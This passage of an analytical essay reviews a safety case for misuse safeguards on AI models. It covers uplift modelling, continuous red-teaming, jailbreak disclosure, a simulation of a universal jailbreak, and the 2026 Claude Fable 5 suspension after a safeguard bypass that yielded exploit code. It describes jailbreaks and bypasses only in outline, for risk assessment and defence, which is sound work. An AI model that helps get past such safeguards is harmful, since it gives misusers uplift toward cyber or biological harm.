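The curves also change as new models come out. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders reanalysed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio, with the research organisation RAND. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), they report that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and p_pre may now be higher than the trial suggests. One of the trial's authors, writing for the research non-profit METR (2026), says nobody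 yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running, and he proposes repeating such trials about twice a year.

### Harms that the method suits badly

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that a representative set of requests is likely to be difficult to specify when there are many routes to a type of harm. They suggest testing on especially easy or nearly harmless tasks. This may well be workable if data or expert judgement supports the choice, but it adds another conservative assumption to an estimate that already has several.

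The safeguards reduce risk less when a harm requires only a few requests. Suppose six answers at the start of a project provided all of the assistant's benefit. At a third of a day per request, evading the safeguards would take two days in total, and the risk in the worked example would fall only from 90 to about 88. The same safeguards halve the risk when novices need three answers every day. To have much effect on a six-answer project, the safeguards would have to delay each answer by days or weeks.

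The method also covers only safeguards on an assistant that the developer hosts. It doesn't address the argument that an openly released model could be safe on balance because it helps society defend itself. The equations could include better societal defences, but their effect would have to be estimated separately because red-teaming the assistant can't measure it.

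## How is the estimate updated after release, and is one month fast enough?

An estimate made before release depends on what a limited number of testers could find. After release, far more people can look for weaknesses. Most of them have no wish to cause harm, but they may share what they find, and a universal jailbreak posted online could give every novice easy access. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep renewing its estimate while the assistant is in use, under three policies:

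- Before release, the developer tests the assistant's capabilities and safeguards. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the risk threshold.
- During deployment, it keeps testing the safeguards. Testers may spend months looking for a way in.
- If the tests predict that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer acts before that happens, within a grace period of one month. It strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

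The first policy requires only that the current estimate be below the threshold. This is weaker than the claim in the safety case that the risk would stay below the threshold for a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. A developer whose estimate was only just below the threshold at release could not support that claim.

The safety case's only evidence that the developer will respond within a month is the developer's policy of doing so. "An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse" suggests in a footnote that developers hold drills before release to practise responding to a new weakness. A record of successful drills would be much better evidence than the policy alone.

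### Testing without gaps

Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing because it reduces the need to extrapolate. Gaps between tests also delay the developer's response. If the developer tests every three months, a jailbreak could circulate for almost three months before anyone at the company starts work on it.

The paper is ambiguous about when the month starts. The safety case counts it from when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote describes it as the time needed to notice and fix the problem. The footnote's version is safer because a jailbreak helps misusers from the day it appears.

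A bug bounty that stays open after release could supply the continuous testing if it follows the original evaluation's procedure. This condition is hard to meet because bounties normally produce a list of jailbreaks, while the uplift model requires data on how long people worked, including those who found nothing. The example developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay, which lets it patch them.

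A bounty also depends on people reporting what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper writes that many companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that almost all existing programmes impose confidentiality agreements that indefinitely stop researchers from telling governments or other developers. A second company with the same weakness may then keep using an estimate that the first company knows is too low.

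Some attackers may also hold back their best methods until a more capable model makes those methods more valuable, as the blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues. In its simple model, an attacker whose jailbreak has an even chance of surviving a year should wait about 13 months if AI capabilities double every 4.3 months. The post is mainly about well-funded groups, which fall outside the paper's scope, but a novice could benefit if such a group sold or leaked its method.

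### What happens when the safeguards fail

Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is short enough by simulating a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly fail. The simulation draws random start dates for the misuse attempts. Until the failure, each novice advances along p_post, the curve for the safeguarded assistant. A universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on everyone has the equivalent of the unprotected assistant.

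Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. The program finds the point on p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant, that has the same chance of success, and each novice continues from there. It then counts the successes among attempts that end on each day and converts them into a yearly risk.

In the worked example, safeguards that add a third of a day to each request reduce the chance of success after t days from t/900 to t/1800. After 60 days, a novice has a 3.3% chance, the same as after 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If the jailbreak appears on day 60, the novice continues from day 30 of the unprotected curve. After another 30 days of work, they reach day 60 of that curve, where the chance is 6.7%, compared with 5% if the safeguards had held.

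Doing the same for all the novices in the worked example shows how the total risk grows:

| Days since the jailbreak | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 9 | 50 |
| 30 | 62 |
| 90 | 75 |
| 360 | 90 |

The rise is gradual because people whose attempts end soon after the jailbreak have had little time to use it. Among the most patient novices, the full effect takes almost a year to appear, because those who finish earlier did part of their work before the jailbreak.

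In the authors' simulation, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak, so a one-month grace period is short enough. But the three-month figure comes from example inputs, and the authors call the one-month period arbitrary. In the table above, a developer with a threshold of 75 would also have three months, while one with a threshold of 50 would have only nine days, with the same assistant and misusers. To have a full month, a developer's initial risk would need to be at most about 73% of its threshold.

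Running the simulation many times does little to show how reliable the three-month figure is, because the runs differ only in when the attempts start. The number of attempts, the curves and the damage stay fixed. Averaging the runs removes the effect of chance start dates but doesn't account for the much larger uncertainty in the experts' estimates. A developer could include that uncertainty by drawing the experts' inputs at random too.

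The result also depends on when in an attempt the harm occurs. The paper's pseudo-code, an outline of the program in an appendix, counts the harm on the day the attempt ends. Suppose instead that a novice could succeed on any day. With the straight-line curves in the worked example, every novice's chance of success would start growing twice as fast on the day of the jailbreak, so the yearly risk would jump from 45 to 90 at once. If the threshold were anywhere between those figures, even a one-day grace period would be too long.

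### The simulation's assumptions

The simulation adds three assumptions to the six in the uplift model, and again only expert assessment supports them. One is that the assistant behaves like the pre-mitigation version once the safeguards fail. This is cautious, because bans and patches would probably still slow some people down.

Another assumption is that a novice's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using, not on how they got there. This lets the program move a novice from one curve to the other, but it could understate the risk. Someone who had done the easier work alone and was stuck on several unanswered questions might use the jailbreak to answer them all in a day, but the simulation would have them continue at the normal pace.

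"An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse" also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. As in the uplift model, this may be false, but the developer has some protection because attempts take time. Suppose that twice as many people start attempts from the day of the jailbreak. In the worked example, the additional attempts add no risk for the first 30 days, because none of them has finished. Then the shortest ones start to finish, and the yearly risk rises from about 62 to about 82. A developer that took five weeks instead of four would miss its deadline just as this rise begins.

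### An error in the pseudo-code

The printed pseudo-code would give the novice in the example a 10% chance of success, which is too high. The code first finds the equivalent point on the unprotected curve and adds the 30 days since the jailbreak, which gives the correct figure of 6.7%. That figure already includes the 3.3% from before the jailbreak, but the last line adds it again.

This overstates the risk, so it could cause a false alarm but doesn't make a developer too confident. The printed formula doubles a novice's estimated chance of success from 3.3% to 6.7% on the day of the jailbreak, before the novice has asked any extra questions. Across all the novices in the worked example, the estimated risk would jump from 45 to 90 that day instead of rising gradually as it does in the table.

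Returning only the second term would correct the error. The pseudo-code also uses an undefined variable, so it can't run as printed. The simulation plotted in the paper may therefore have come from different code without the return error.

### When a month is too long

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They mostly consider projects that take days or weeks of work with the assistant. For faster threats, they think the developer probably could not update its safeguards in time, and they leave these threats to future work.

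Some cyberattacks may belong in this group. Even if an attack takes hundreds of exchanges with the assistant, a program could make them in hours, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how long the developer has to respond. Continuous testing would help only if the developer found the jailbreak before an attacker did, or could cut off access almost immediately.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

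A case from June 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a developer can act. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, outside companies and two governments had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

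Within three days, the US government had learned of a way past them. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

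The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how long it would take to find another way around the safeguards.

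Anthropic withdrew the assistant within hours and brought it back with a new safeguard 19 days later. Both steps took less than the paper's one month, which supports its claim that a developer can restrict access in time if it has to. But the government forced the decision. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

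A policy of restricting access is harder to follow after release than to write beforehand. The incident doesn't show whether a developer would restrict access voluntarily when it disputes the evidence. It is also weak evidence of how governments will treat jailbreaks in general, because the administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. Kahn notes that some observers saw the order as a further attempt to punish the company.

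### A dispute about the baseline

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave people nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration.

In the uplift model, this is a claim about p_none, the chance of success without the assistant. Novices without Fable 5 would still have other companies' models. If those models help them just as much, p_none is high and the jailbreak adds little uplift, even though the safeguards failed to block the request. Even if the red team measured the time needed for the bypass perfectly, that would not settle the disagreement.

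Anthropic's comparison is relevant evidence, but it covers only the few tasks in the Amazon report. To show that the bypass added no uplift, Anthropic would also have to show that the bypass didn't work on tasks that weaker models can't do. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, and that US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

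Every company could use the same defence. If two companies offer equally useful assistants, each with safeguards that double the time an attempt takes, the risk in the worked example is 45 with either assistant or both, and 22.5 with neither. Each company can truthfully say that its own uplift is zero, because novices would otherwise use the other assistant, even though together the companies have doubled the risk. Comparing total risk with the threshold would reveal this, but it would not show which company should act.

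### Scoring a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were most urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. The draft applies to cyber misuse and scores each jailbreak on four criteria, which correspond roughly to parts of the uplift model:

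| Criterion | What it measures | Closest part of the uplift model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The gap between p_pre and p_none |
| Breadth | How many different tasks the same technique works on | How many requests one method fulfils, and so the shape of E(r) |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The further time each request takes once the attacker has the method |
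| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The time before the first request succeeds |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, which is how the uplift model combines its inputs. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets level 0, just as an assistant that offers no advantage over existing tools produces no uplift. Reviewers may raise the level but never lower it, so any adjustment makes the rating more cautious.

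The scale leaves out how many people might use the jailbreak and how long they would persist. A developer can therefore use it to rank findings quickly, but not to determine whether yearly risk has passed a threshold. The scale also gives more weight to helping experts, since capability gain depends partly on whether the output is useful to specialists as well as novices, whereas Clymer and colleagues' model covers only help for novices. A jailbreak that turned many beginners into mediocre attackers could score modestly on the scale but add a lot to their estimate.

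For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. These measures suit fast attacks better than a one-month grace period does, provided that someone reports the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates the effect of a changing baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The paper's three policies require continuous tests of the safeguards but set no schedule for re-estimating p_none. As rival tools improved, a developer that kept using its original figure would overstate its uplift and understate the total risk.
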